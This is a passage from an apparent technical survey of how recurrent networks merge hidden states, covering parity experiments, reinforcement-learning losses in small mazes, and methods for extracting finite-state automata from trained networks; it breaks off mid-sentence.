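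Van Rossem and Saxe trained a network with one recurrent layer of 100 ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs and output zero otherwise. They trained it on all strings up to length 10, using stochastic gradient descent for 1,000 passes through the data, without momentum or regularization. After each pass they extracted a finite-state machine, counting two hidden vectors as one state if they were closer than about 1 per cent of the standard deviation of the vectors.

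At first the machine's outputs were random, and it had few states because small weights put all the vectors close together. It then grew into a complete tree, with a separate branch for every string in the training data. States began to merge around the time the training error reached zero, and continued until every transition led to an existing state. The error on longer strings, which had not improved until then, dropped suddenly at all lengths. The network remained accurate on strings of up to 10,000 symbols, a thousand times longer than any it had trained on. The average distance between hidden vectors never fell during training, so the machine did not lose states merely because the whole set of vectors shrank.

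A finite machine would produce such a jump. Suppose each of its states can be reached with a string of nine symbols or fewer. Adding a symbol gives a string that is still in the training data, so the data cover every transition out of every state. A longer string only repeats these transitions, so the network stays correct at any length. Van Rossem and Saxe claim that the training data need only contain all strings up to a length equal to the number of states in the task's own automaton, which is two for parity. That looks too low for a machine with redundant states, which could be right on all those strings but go wrong at a transition that none of them uses.

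All 103,460 pairs of merged histories had the same targets after every continuation, as the model requires. But parity is a weak test of this requirement, because two strings with the same parity now will also have the same parity after any shared continuation. The task therefore cannot show whether the network merges histories by their current output or by their future behaviour. Also, once the training error is zero, two histories with different targets can hardly have almost identical vectors.

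Better evidence comes from varying the amount of data and the size of the initial weights. All the networks fitted their training data. With too little data or initial weights that were too large, the network kept a full tree of states and did no better than chance on 30 strings of length 100. With enough data and small enough initial weights, the number of states fell sharply and accuracy on the same test rose to 100 per cent. The merger condition implies a boundary between these two outcomes, but we can't use it to predict where the boundary lies because $C$ is unknown.

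The condition does not explain why the tree appears first. In the model above, two vectors with matching targets can only move closer together. Van Rossem and Saxe attribute this to an approximation that makes the two vectors move symmetrically. In a second version of the model, each vector can move at its own speed, and a pair with matching targets may separate before merging, but only if one vector learns faster than the other. The vector for a longer history should learn faster because the network has applied the same weights more times to produce it, and each application contributes to the gradient. In the experiment, pairs that differed more in length did separate more often before merging. The whole fall in the number of states after its peak also came from pairs that first separated and then merged.

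### Why redundant states remain

The merger condition explains some of the parity network's extra states, since pairs that include a short history have a small $m$ and fail the condition even when longer histories pass it. As the condition predicts, mergers in the experiment began only above a certain length. Even above that length, many pairs with matching targets stayed apart. Van Rossem and Saxe suggest that some of these never came close together during training, in which case a theory of nearby vectors does not apply to them. The network can generalize fully without merging these pairs, as long as enough others merge to make the machine finite.

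To find out what the surplus states do, van Rossem and Saxe applied Hopcroft's algorithm, a fast minimization method from 1971. It splits blocks of states on the same principle as the maze procedure, but after a split it often needs to recheck only the smaller part, so its running time grows in proportion to $n \log n$ for $n$ states.

In the machine from the parity network, the symbol 1 takes every state with output 0 to a state with output 1, and vice versa. The symbol 0 leaves the output unchanged. The two starting blocks, one for each output, therefore never split, and the algorithm returns the two-state machine for parity.

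Separate hidden states, then, do not necessarily mean that the network treats the situations differently. An observer could tell from the parity network's hidden vector which of several short strings it had just read, although no present or future output depends on the difference. Similarly, a maze network might keep "L" and "L, corridor" apart only because both histories are short. Van Rossem and Saxe draw a similar conclusion for neuroscience. Different animals may have learned different but equivalent versions of one algorithm, and comparisons of their neural activity should allow for this.

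### Other tasks, other networks and what the model leaves out

Van Rossem and Saxe repeated the experiment on tasks generated from random automata with up to seven states. In these tasks, two histories can have the same output now but different outputs later, which never happens in parity. They found similar results, both on these tasks and when a network with tanh units learned parity. When they added a sudden jump to the readout, the states still merged, but less smoothly. Merging therefore doesn't seem to require strict continuity, as long as bringing two vectors together brings their outputs together on average.

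Transformers, unlike recurrent networks, have no hidden state to carry forward and instead use attention to weigh the items of a sequence against one another. In a one-layer transformer that learned subtraction modulo 96, the attention patterns first separated and then merged, but the hidden-layer vectors showed no clear merging. The number of states counted depends heavily on the tolerance. Van Rossem and Saxe chose a value slightly above the largest distance at the start of training, because much larger or smaller values gave either a single state or the maximum number at every point.

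Later work supports parts of this account, mostly by measuring accuracy on long sequences rather than counting merged states. One part concerns whether states that have merged only within a tolerance stay merged, since small differences could build up over thousands of steps. *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics* (Chung, Choi and Kim, 2026) shows why this depends on the form of the update. In an affine network, the new hidden vector for a given input is a linear function of the old one plus a constant. For parity, the input "1, 1" has to return both the "even" and "odd" vectors to where they were. An affine map that leaves two points in place does the same to every point on the line through them, so an error along that line never shrinks. A nonlinear update can leave both points in place and still draw nearby vectors towards each of them.

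Their experiments largely support this. After training on sequences of up to 60 symbols, tanh networks kept at least 90 per cent accuracy at length 1,000 on parity and two harder tasks. Most affine networks failed at much shorter lengths on the harder tasks. On parity, several affine networks also reached 1,000, because an uncorrected error there only changes sign at each 1 and need not grow. These figures come from the best of several configurations, with three random seeds each, so they show what a design can achieve but not how often it does. Chung and colleagues do not test the merger condition, but their result gives a reason nearly merged vectors can stay together in a nonlinear network.

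Testing on long strings can also reveal failures that don't show up in training accuracy. In *RNN Generalization to Omega-Regular Languages*, Pert, Alrajeh and Russo (2025) trained recurrent networks on 27 tasks whose automata had between 3 and 105 states. The training sequences had at most 64 symbols, and the test sequences up to 512. On 25 of the tasks, the networks averaged at least 98 per cent accuracy beyond the training lengths. On the other two, accuracy was perfect at first, began to drop at around 300 and 345 symbols, and eventually fell to chance. A network can thus succeed at more than four times its training length without having learned the task's full automaton. Pert and colleagues used regularization, ran each task once and did not count hidden states, so merging may or may not explain the successes.

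Results from a different recurrent design give some support to the role of data. *Length Generalization with Log-Depth Recurrent Units* (2026) identifies the maximum training length as the main influence on how well networks handle longer sequences in regular tasks, those that a finite automaton can solve. One task needed training sequences of up to 60 symbols for perfect accuracy, while two others needed up to 100 for perfect or nearly perfect accuracy. The paper's explanation is that shorter sequences leave out rare combinations of inputs, which could be true whether or not states merge.

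Extra training data and small initial weights help less reliably in transformers. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) tested transformers on 100 regular languages. On those outside a formal class called C-RASP, transformers failed beyond the training lengths even with extra training data. *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (2026) examined the effect of initial weights. With very large weights, almost every run learned the method that fails on longer lists, but with very small weights, only about half of the runs learned the method that works on them.

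Van Rossem and Saxe leave out noise, regularization and interactions among more than two nearby states. Each of these may matter. According to the Kempner Institute's *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy Across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, structural regularization makes separately trained networks more alike in behaviour, hidden dynamics and weights, so it could also affect which states merge. Noise can change the form of the solution altogether. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models* (2025), recurrent networks learned to reproduce the statistics of random processes. Their hidden states at first settled at a single point but later circled in orbits sustained by noise, which a short list of merged states would describe poorly.

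Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026) take a different approach to such tasks in *Sequential Group Composition*. They study two-layer networks that receive a whole sequence at once, and explain learning by the order in which the networks pick up the task's frequency components, rather than by merging. Van Rossem and Saxe's model assumes a known target for every output. An agent that learns from rewards has no such targets, so the pull between its hidden states must have another source.

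## How the training signal decides which states stay apart

In reinforcement learning, the loss determines how experience changes the network's weights, so the same two hidden states can move closer together under one loss and farther apart under another. A policy loss raises the probability of actions that led to high returns, where the return is the sum of the rewards from that step on. A value loss trains the network to predict the return, and a prediction loss trains it to predict observations or rewards.

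### What each loss requires

Suppose an agent chooses between right and left. The readout scores each action by comparing the hidden vector $h$ with a weight vector, $w_R$ or $w_L$, and turns the scores into probabilities $\pi_R$ and $\pi_L$. REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, multiplies the gradient of the chosen action's log-probability by the return. Averaged over the agent's choices at one step, the resulting push on $h$ is

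$$\pi_R\,\pi_L\,(Q_R - Q_L)\,(w_R - w_L),$$

where $Q_R$ and $Q_L$ are the average returns after each action. If right is better in two states, both hidden vectors receive a push in the same direction, and only the sizes differ. The expression gives no direct reason to separate the two states. It also shrinks towards zero as the agent becomes certain of either action.

A value loss penalizes a network for giving two states the same hidden vector when their returns differ. The network predicts the same return for both, and its best prediction is the average of their returns, weighted by how often the agent visits each state. If the agent visits the states in proportions $p$ and $1-p$, and their returns differ by $\Delta$, the mean squared error cannot fall below $p(1-p)\Delta^2$ unless gradient descent moves the vectors apart.

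Errors at later steps also matter, because training passes them back through the update to earlier hidden vectors. In the cue-and-corridor maze, L1 and R1 call for the same action and have the same value, so the pull that separates them has to come from the junction. For a corridor of fixed length and an agent that already turns correctly, the losses compare as follows:

| What the network learns to output | Separates L0 from L1? | Separates L1 from R1? | Separates L2 from R2? |
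|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | No | Through the junction | Yes |
| Value of the state | Yes | No | No |
| Value of each action | Yes | Through the junction | Yes |
| Next observation | Yes | No | No |
| Reward after each action | No | Through the junction | Yes |

The policy loss preserves only the distinctions that the behaviour needs. Predicting the next observation preserves the position but not the cue, since the junction looks the same on both sides. Predicting the reward as well preserves the cue too. *Reinformed Dreamer* (2026) cites the general result that a recurrent summary of the history is sufficient for optimal control if it encodes the probabilities of the reward and the next observation after each action. Such a summary may still hold information that the policy doesn't need, such as the position here.

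### McCallum's maze

In *A Study of State Aliasing in Structured Prediction with RNNs*, El Asri and Trischler (2019) ran an early test of whether policy-gradient training merges states that share a best action. They used a maze with three decision points from Andrew McCallum's 1996 work. The agent starts at $x_3$, moves to $x_1$ or $x_2$, and makes one more choice, which ends the episode.

| Decision point | Reward for right | Reward for left |
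|---|---|---|
| $x_3$ | −0.5, then on to $x_1$ | −0.7, then on to $x_2$ |
| $x_1$ | 0.7 | −1 |
| $x_2$ | 1 | −1.3 |

The best policy goes left and then right, for a total of 0.3. Going right twice earns 0.2. Right is the best action at both $x_1$ and $x_2$ and nothing follows it, so the two states are behaviour-equivalent under the best policy. But their values differ, and McCallum used the maze to show that merging them can keep an agent from learning that policy.

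El Asri and Trischler gave their networks an input that identified the current decision point, so the task required no memory. The networks were LSTMs and gated recurrent units (GRUs, a simpler related design), each with a hidden state of two numbers. They ran each setting 50 times, with 2,000 episodes per run. Every run ended with either the best policy or a policy of choosing right twice, which counts as a failure.

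| Training | LSTM failures | GRU failures |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 14 | 10 |
| REINFORCE with an entropy bonus | 6 | 1 |
| REINFORCE with a baseline from a separate network | 17 | 0 |
| REINFORCE with a baseline from the same network | 11 | 0 |
| DQN | 5 | 2 |
| REINFORCE, with left as the best action at $x_1$ | 0 | 4 |

An entropy bonus rewards the agent for keeping its action probabilities spread out. A baseline is a prediction of the return, which REINFORCE subtracts from the actual return. DQN learns action values instead of a policy. (For DQN, the paper's text gives lower failure rates than the counts in its table, used here.)

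El Asri and Trischler concluded that the policy loss merged the hidden states at $x_1$ and $x_2$, and that this stopped the agent from learning the first choice. In a failed run they plotted, the distance between the two states soon fell to zero. In a successful run, it grew as the probability of going left at $x_3$ rose. They argued that DQN should avoid the problem because it has to predict different values at $x_1$ and $x_2$. They attributed DQN's few failures to too little exploration, since the hidden states in those runs had not merged.

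### Whether merging explains the failures

McCallum's argument applies to bootstrapped learning, as in DQN, where the network's own estimate for the next state replaces the rewards still to come. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ share a hidden vector, they also share an estimate $v$, so the first choice is between $-0.5+v$ and $-0.7+v$. Right has the higher estimate whatever $v$ is. If the agent visits both states equally often and goes right in each, $v$ is 0.85 and the estimates are 0.35 and 0.15, which ranks the two actions in the wrong order.

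*A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2025) gives a similar example, in which an agent enters one of two doors and stays locked in the dark room behind it. One room gives a reward of 1 at every step and the other gives none. No action matters once the agent is inside, so merging the rooms does not make it act any worse. With a discount factor of 0.9 and equal chances of starting in either room, the merged "dark" state has a value of 5. Bootstrapping from that state would value both doors at 4.5, although their true values are 9 and 0.

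The REINFORCE update in the appendix to El Asri and Trischler's paper weights each action by the sum of the rewards from that step to the end of the episode, so it does not bootstrap. If the agent goes right at both later states, going right first earns 0.2 and going left first earns 0.3, whether or not the hidden states have merged. The merger alone therefore does not stop REINFORCE from learning the better first action.

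Early in training, however, the second choice is close to random. Let $q$ be the probability of going right at both $x_1$ and $x_2$. The average returns are then

$$\text{right first: } -1.5 + 1.7q, \qquad \text{left first: } -2 + 2.3q.$$

At $q = 0.5$ they are −0.65 and −0.85, so REINFORCE favours going right first. Left becomes better only once $q$ exceeds 5/6, and its advantage never exceeds 0.1. By then the agent may rarely go left. If it does so 1 per cent of the time, the push towards left is about a fiftieth as strong as the initial push towards right. Committing early to going right could produce the same failures even without merging, and it would also explain why the entropy bonus reduces them.

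But early commitment doesn't easily explain the control, in which El Asri and Trischler swapped the rewards at $x_1$ so that left became the best action there. A random second choice still gives −0.65 and −0.85, so the initial preference for right is the same. Yet the LSTM's failures fell from 14 to 0. The GRU's fell from 10 to 4, a difference small enough to be chance.

The two-token version of the maze raises the same difficulty. Each choice now consists of two tokens, each "right" or "left", and at $x_3$ the first token determines where the agent goes. El Asri and Trischler trained a GRU encoder and decoder with REINFORCE under three reward functions:

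| Best tokens at $x_1$ | Best tokens at $x_2$ | Failures in 50 runs | Average advantage of "right" as first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| left, then either | right, then either | 5 | 0.3 |
| right, then either | right, then either | 46 | 2.0 |
| right, right | right, left | 15 | 1.0 |

The last column, which follows from their reward tables, averages over $x_1$ and $x_2$ with the remaining token chosen at random. The cases with 5 and 46 failures have identical returns under random play, so the initial preference cannot explain the gap between them. Merging does not easily explain it either. In the case with 46 failures, the same tokens are best at both states, so a merged network could still get the full benefit of going left first. In the case with 15, merging hurts, because a network that outputs "right, right" at both states earns −2 by going left first.

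Failures become more common as the advantage of "right" at the second choice grows. This may be because learning to go right there also pushes the network towards right at $x_3$. A recurrent network computes its second hidden vector partly from its first, so a gradient that moves the second vector towards "right" can also move the first. In the single-token control, the pushes at $x_1$ and $x_2$ are in opposite directions and largely cancel. This explanation fits both the control and the order of the failures in the two-token maze, and it does not depend on the distance between the hidden states for $x_1$ and $x_2$. Logistic regression and a small non-recurrent network did not fail in 50 runs, which would also fit the explanation, since no gradient passes between steps in those models.

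El Asri and Trischler did not test this possibility. Blocking the gradient from the second choice to the first hidden vector could test it, and adding a loss term that keeps $x_1$ and $x_2$ apart could test their own explanation. Without such an intervention, the plots show that merging and failure occurred together in some runs, but not which caused the other.

A baseline from a separate network removed the GRU's failures as completely as a shared one did, even though it cannot shape the policy's hidden state. The GRU's improvement therefore need not have come from the value loss separating states. A baseline also makes the updates less erratic. Without one, a negative return lowers the probability of whichever action the agent tried, even if that action was the better one.

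Exploration mattered more in the larger experiment, a text game in which the agent has to "go west" twice in an 11-step quest. With both an entropy bonus and a shared value loss, 3 of 50 runs failed, compared with 22 with the entropy bonus alone and 45 with the value loss alone. In the plotted run, as the hidden states at the two "go west" points moved closer together, the agent became more likely to go east at the last step, a move that had been correct after the earlier "go west". The two points require the same action but lead to different futures, so merging their hidden states would lose information the policy needs.

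The difference between bootstrapped and full returns can also serve as a training signal. *Mitigating Partial Observability in Sequential Decision Processes via the Lambda Discrepancy* (2024) trains two recurrent value networks, one that relies more on bootstrapping than the other, and adds the gap between their estimates to the loss. The gap is zero if the state representation contains everything relevant from the past, and almost always positive if the agent's observations leave something out. In McCallum's maze with $x_1$ and $x_2$ merged, the bootstrapped estimate for going right first would be 0.35 and the full-return estimate 0.2. The agent often did significantly better than one with a single value network, and never did worse.

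### Merging after the policy has settled

In the successful run that El Asri and Trischler plotted, the hidden states for $x_1$ and $x_2$ moved apart, the agent learned to go left, and then the distance between the states fell almost to zero again. This merger did no harm because the agent no longer visited $x_1$. El Asri and Trischler did not establish why the distance fell.

Part of the explanation may be that the loss covers only what the agent experiences. *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) describes how an agent's trajectories narrow as it settles on a policy, until it repeats the same transitions. Once $x_1$ no longer appears in those trajectories, no error depends on its hidden vector, which then changes only as a side effect of training on $x_3$ and $x_2$. This explains why training does not prevent a merger, but not why the vector moves in the direction it does. The merger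 condition from supervised training does not explain the direction either, because it requires both histories to keep appearing in the data.

Hidden vectors for states with the same best action may also converge because the same direction is ideal for all of them. A vector of limited length makes an action most probable when it points in the direction that most favours that action over the others, and this direction is the same for every state where the action is best. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Imitate Optimal Policy*, looked for this effect in policy networks trained with REINFORCE on a small grid world. They made each of four actions best in equally many states and had the agent visit all states equally often. The activations just before the readout converged to one point per action, with the four points spread at equal angles. The same happened in a car-racing game, but not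 in Breakout or Pong.

Zhou and colleagues also prove that the collapse is optimal even with unbalanced states if the readout is fixed in advance at those equal angles. Their proof treats each state's activation as a vector that can take any value within a length limit, and they define the activation as a function of the current state alone. In a recurrent agent, complete collapse by action would merge L1 with R1 and lose the cue.

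### When rewards do not distinguish the states

A policy loss separates states through their later consequences, but those consequences may not differ until the agent has learned to use the distinction. In *When Does Reward Teach State?* (Allchin, 2026), an agent with a 128-unit GRU shares control of a hidden automaton with a random environment. At each step, either the agent or the environment supplies the next symbol, each with probability one half. The agent observes every symbol but never the automaton's state, and it earns a reward of 1 if the automaton ends in an accepting state.

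If the automaton tracks parity, accepting an even number of ones, the best possible success rate is 0.75, because an agent that knows the parity always succeeds if it chooses the last symbol and succeeds half the time otherwise. Under random play, "odd" and "even" both lead to success half the time as long as at least one symbol remains. The two states therefore have the same value, and neither a policy loss nor a value loss pushes the network to separate them. The agent would have to start remembering the parity and acting on it at about the same time.

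Allchin measured what the hidden state held with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to identify the automaton's state from the network's activations. The gap is the probe's accuracy minus the accuracy of always guessing the commonest state. A2C is a policy-gradient method with a learned value baseline, and PPO is a stronger method of the same family. The figures below are means over five seeds, with rewards as a fraction of the best possible:

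| Task and method | Reward | Probe gap |
|---|---|---|
| Parity, A2C | 0.66 | 0.01 |
| Parity, PPO | 0.79 | 0.13 |
| Remainder modulo 3, A2C | 0.51 | 0.02 |
| Remainder modulo 3, PPO | 0.96 | 0.34 |

Random play earns 0.67 on parity and 0.48 on the remainder task, so A2C learned almost nothing on either. The same architecture can represent both states perfectly when trained on the correct labels. With five times as much training, A2C reached a reward of 0.95 and a gap of 0.34 on the remainder task, but on parity it stayed at random play's level.

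Allchin's explanation concerns how quickly random symbols erase the effect of an early action. For automata in which no symbol ever sends two states to the same successor, and random symbols steadily shrink the differences between states, the expected training signal for an action $s$ steps before the end is at most

$$B\sqrt{|Q|}\,\big(c + (1-c)\,\sigma\big)^s.$$

Here $|Q|$ is the number of states, $c$ is the agent's chance of controlling each later step, $B$ limits the size of the policy's gradient, and $\sigma$ is the factor by which one random symbol shrinks differences between the states' chances of success. For parity $\sigma$ is 0, and with $c = 0.5$ the bound halves at every step. The bound assumes that the agent's later actions do not respond to the action in question or to the symbols after it. An agent that tracks parity violates this assumption, so the bound explains why learning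 is slow to start but does not show that it must fail.

Automata in which no symbol merges states were also hard to learn in a larger sample. Allchin generated 153 random automata and counted a failure if the probe recovered less than half of the possible improvement over guessing. PPO agents failed on 86 of the 103 automata of this type and on 20 of the other 50. Some of these failures could have been harmless if the automata had more states than the task needs, so Allchin merged states with the same optimal value and optimal actions at every remaining length. This did not change any classification.

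### Prediction as an additional signal

If the hidden variable affects something the agent will observe, a prediction loss can train the network to separate states it would otherwise merge. Allchin tested this on the remainder modulo 5 by adding one extra symbol to each observation. With probability $\beta$ this symbol identified the automaton's state, and otherwise it was noise. The network also learned to predict the extra symbol before receiving it.

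At $\beta = 0$ there was nothing to predict, and the probe gap was 0.14. At $\beta = 0.1$ the agent reached a reward of 0.93 and a gap of 0.47. Most of that gain came from the more informative observations, since an agent that received them without the prediction loss reached 0.90 and 0.38. The loss helped more on much longer episodes, where it raised the reward from 0.61 to 0.80. In a separate test on parity and the remainder modulo 3, training the network to predict the current symbol did not help and sometimes lowered the reward. Half of those symbols are drawn at random, independently of the state.

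Results from tasks with several agents are mixed. In *Predictive Auxiliary Learning for Belief-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), each agent learned to predict its teammates' movements and reward information from its hidden state, which improved performance in a pursuit game and in simulated football. *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained one recurrent encoder on four prediction losses at once and found that the benefit varied between settings. Four separate encoders with about the same total number of parameters helped in every setting tried. The four losses may favour different groupings of situations and interfere when they share a hidden state, though this cannot be established from scores alone.

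A loss can also prescribe the contents of the hidden state more directly. *Hidden States as Value Gradients* (Leeftink, Hinne and van Gerven, 2026) trains the hidden state to match the gradient of the value estimate, which indicates how the value would change if the situation changed slightly. Under this loss, two situations of equal value would need different hidden vectors if their values responded differently to a small change. The loss improved policies on difficult locomotion tasks, including some with simulated humanoids.

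### The same loss with a different update

The form of the update also affects which states stay apart. Schlegel and colleagues tested this in Ring World, a circle of ten positions in which only one produces a distinctive observation. The agent moves clockwise or anticlockwise at random and learns 20 predictions about when it would reach the distinctive position if it kept going in one direction. The correct predictions depend only on the agent's current position and differ at all ten, so the ideal hidden states would form ten groups, one for each position, whichever way the agent arrived.

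They compared two ways of including the last action $a$. With $x_t$ standing for the observation together with the old hidden state, the additive and multiplicative updates are, respectively,

$$h_t = \tanh(W x_t + u_a + b), \qquad h_t = \tanh(W_a x_t).$$

The additive update shifts the input to tanh by the same vector $u_a$ at every position. The multiplicative update has a separate weight matrix for each action, so an action's effect can depend more freely on the agent's position. That suits Ring World, where the destination of a "clockwise" move depends on where the agent starts.

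Schlegel and colleagues trained each design for 300,000 steps in 50 runs, with roughly equal numbers of weights. The multiplicative network had the lowest prediction error. It also learned when training passed errors back through only six steps, fewer than a full circuit of the ring. To look for a reason, they collected 1,000 steps of hidden states from single trained networks and plotted them in two dimensions with t-SNE, a method designed to keep near neighbours together. They first compared both designs on the seed that was best for the additive network, then compared them using each design's median seed.

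They report that both designs separated hidden states by the last action. With the best seed, the additive network grouped states strongly by action and only partly by position, while the multiplicative network grouped together most arrivals at the same position. With the median seeds, the additive network did not separate the positions at all, and the multiplicative network grouped states much as it had with the best seed.

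The error curves are solid evidence that the designs perform differently. The plots are weak evidence about hidden states because they cover only two of the 50 seeds for each design, and Schlegel and colleagues judged them by eye. A t-SNE plot can also exaggerate or create gaps between groups, and its layout depends on settings such as the assumed number of neighbours. Measuring distances between the original hidden vectors in all 50 runs would show more reliably whether the multiplicative network merges arrivals from the two directions.

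The advantage also depends on the task. In Bakker's T-maze, the agent's moves do not change what the cue means. The designs had similar median success there, and a GRU without action input did best. Schlegel and colleagues then made the agent turn and face different directions, so the meaning of an observation depended on the agent's earlier turns. Networks without action input could not learn this version, additive networks did not learn it within 300,000 steps, and multiplicative networks did best.

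## Extracting a finite set of states from a trained network

In the Ring World plots, a viewer has to decide by eye which hidden states belong together. Extraction methods replace this judgement with an explicit rule. Researchers usually run the network, collect its hidden vectors, divide them into groups, and give each group an output and a next group for every input. The result is a finite-state machine that they can run alongside the network and compare with it. The methods differ mainly in whether they group vectors by the distance between them, by the network's later behaviour, or by a mixture of the two.

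The maze network with two hidden numbers, one for the position and one for the cue (±0.01), is a good test case because L1 and R1 are close together but must stay in separate groups. L0 and L1 may share a group even though they are far apart.

### Grids and clusters

The oldest methods divide the space of hidden vectors before considering any transitions. *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* (2026) traces clustering to work by Giles and others in 1991 and 1992, which recovered automata from networks trained on simple artificial languages. It also cites Casey's 1996 proof that a network that robustly learns a regular language must organize its hidden states to correspond to the automaton for that language. The proof gives a reason to expect hidden states to form groups, but a particular clustering method may still miss them.

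*Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) describes the grid method of Omlin and Giles (1996), who divided the range of each hidden unit into $q$ equal intervals and treated two vectors as the same state if they fell in the same cell. Starting from the network's initial vector, they fed in each possible symbol, noted which cell the new vector fell in, and continued from every cell they had not seen before. The first vector to reach a cell determined the output and transitions of the whole cell. With two intervals per unit, the grid has 256 cells for a network of 8 units and about $10^{30}$ for a network of 100.

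K-means clustering avoids this growth by placing $k$ centres among the recorded vectors to minimize the squared distances from the vectors to their nearest centres. It treats two vectors as the same if they have the same nearest centre. For the two-number network, three clusters would be the three positions. Four clusters would match the size of the smallest correct machine but would still be wrong, because a fourth centre reduces the squared distances most by splitting one of the three positions into its L and R halves. L0 and L1 would never share a cluster, and at least one position would still mix the two cues.

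If L1 and R1 share a cluster, "junction" leads to a left turn from one vector and a right turn from the other. The extracted machine may not show this conflict. If the extraction method keeps only the first transition it encounters, or only the most common one, the machine has a single next state and always turns the same way, even though the network turns correctly. The method in *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* also starts from the most common transition, but then splits states to resolve such conflicts.

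Weiss and colleagues object that grids and clusters both fix the division of the state space in advance and provide no way to tell when it is too coarse. In practice, researchers try several values of $q$ or $k$ and choose the machine that looks best by some rule of thumb.

### Queries and counterexamples

Weiss and colleagues instead determine the states from the network's behaviour, using L*, an algorithm Dana Angluin published in 1987. L* learns an automaton from two kinds of query. A membership query tests whether a given string belongs to the language. An equivalence query tests whether a proposed automaton is correct and, if it isn't, returns a string on which it fails. L* treats two histories as the same state until it finds a continuation after which their outputs differ. This is the Myhill–Nerode criterion, applied to the continuations tried so far.

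Membership queries are easy to answer, because one can run the string through the network. Equivalence queries are hard, since there are infinitely many strings to check. Weiss and colleagues therefore build a second, rougher automaton from the hidden vectors, at first with all vectors in a single group. They explore the two automata in parallel and look for two kinds of conflict:

- **The network and the proposed automaton classify a string differently.** The string is a counterexample, and L* revises its proposal.
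- **One group of hidden vectors matches two different states of the proposed automaton.** Some continuation must distinguish those two states, so the researchers add it to both histories and run the results through the network. If the proposed automaton is wrong about either string, that string is a counterexample. If it is right about both, the group of vectors is too coarse and has to be split.

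Suppose L* has proposed the four-state machine for the maze, but L1 and R1 are still in one group of vectors. The exploration reaches this group through "L, corridor" and again through "R, corridor", which belong to different states of the proposed machine. The distinguishing continuation is "junction". If the network turns left after one history and right after the other, the group must be split, however close the two vectors are. If the network turns the same way after both, it has lost the cue, and the proposed machine is wrong. (Weiss and colleagues work with networks that accept or reject strings, but the same test applies when the outputs are actions.)

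The method splits a group by training a support vector machine, a classifier that leaves as wide a margin as possible between two sets of points. Each split adds exactly one group. The method never divides vectors merely because they are far apart, and every state in the final automaton corresponds to a difference in behaviour on some actual string. The number of states therefore does not show whether the hidden state contains redundant copies, such as those in van Rossem and Saxe's parity network.

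The search for counterexamples also showed that some networks with perfect accuracy on their training and test data had not learned the intended language, and it found strings that they misclassified. But agreement between the two automata does not guarantee that either matches the network. For some networks, extraction was slow and produced automata with more than 30,000 states, so Weiss and colleagues set limits on time or size and used the last automaton proposed.

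L* also needs a finite list of input symbols, but an agent may receive images or sensor readings. *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) addresses this with a type of automaton that can handle infinitely many inputs and is learned from recorded data without queries. Another problem with agents is that L* may test strings that the environment never produces, such as "L, junction" in the maze, and an arbitrary response from the network to one of them can add states to the automaton.

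### Merging a tree of histories

Merrill and Tsilivis (2022), in *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, require agreement in both output and hidden vector. They first build a tree with one state for every beginning of every sample string, labelled with the network's decision to accept or reject. Each state also keeps the hidden vector that the network had at that point. Two states $i$ and $j$ may merge if they satisfy

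$$\text{output}_i = \text{output}_j \qquad \text{and} \qquad \cos(h_i, h_j) > 1 - \kappa.$$

The cosine is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles, so $\kappa$ sets how much the directions of two merged states' vectors may differ. After each merger, the combined state keeps the transitions of both original states. Mergers create loops in the tree that let the machine process strings longer than any in the sample. Minimization then removes any remaining redundancy.

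Merrill and Tsilivis show the effect of $\kappa$ using the language of strings that repeat "ab" zero or more times. The smallest automaton for this language has two states, not counting the failure state for invalid strings.

| $\kappa$ | Largest angle between merged vectors | Extracted automaton |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60° | Two states, but accepts only the empty string |
| 0.4 | 53° | Correct and almost minimal |
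| 0.01 | 8° | Correct but highly redundant; two states after minimization |

The loosest and strictest settings both end with two states, but only the strictest gives the right language, so a small number of states is no evidence that an extraction has worked. Setting $\kappa$ too small leaves extra states that minimization can remove afterwards, but setting it too large merges states that should stay separate, and minimization cannot split them again. This favours a strict setting, and Merrill and Tsilivis used $\kappa = 0.01$ in most of their experiments.

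They also give a theoretical reason for a strict threshold. Training tends to push tanh units towards their limits of −1 and +1. In a network of 100 units, all at these limits, two vectors that differ in a single unit have a cosine of 0.98, so requiring a cosine above 0.99 merges only identical vectors. According to their proof, this still holds for units that are not quite at their limits if each vector, scaled to length 1, is within about 0.029 of its limiting version.

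The Tomita languages are a standard set of seven small regular languages over two symbols. From 300 sample strings of length 10, Merrill and Tsilivis recovered the correct automaton for six of them on every attempt and for the seventh in three of five attempts. K-means with 20 clusters and majority votes also recovered the same six. On the seventh, it produced a single state and matched only 57 per cent of test strings, not much better than chance.

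The same experiments provide separate evidence that training merges hidden states. All the networks reached perfect accuracy within one or two passes through the data. On six of the languages, further training tended to reduce the number of states in the unminimized automaton, though the number sometimes rose suddenly. On one of the harder languages, a network trained for 20 passes yielded the correct automaton from far fewer strings than one trained for two, although both were equally accurate.

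In the two-number network, however, even $\kappa = 0.01$ is too loose. L1 and R1 merge because both have "forward" as the correct action and the cosine between their vectors is 0.9998. "Junction" then leads from the merged state to both L2 and R2. A standard construction can turn a language recognizer with two possible next states into an equivalent deterministic automaton, but an agent has to choose a single action, so here the conflict shows that the merger was wrong. L0 and L1 could safely merge, but they stay separate until minimization because their vectors are almost at right angles.

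### Quantized bottlenecks

Koul and colleagues designed their method for agents with continuous observations. Unlike the other methods, theirs changes the network itself. It uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a short code and then reconstructs the input from the code:

$$b(x) = D\big(\text{quantize}(E(x))\big)$$

The encoder $E$ turns a vector $x$ into a list of numbers between −1 and 1. The quantizer rounds each number to −1, 0 or +1, and the decoder $D$ reconstructs the vector from the rounded code. Two hidden vectors count as the same if they have the same code.

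The last layer of the encoder uses a special activation function:

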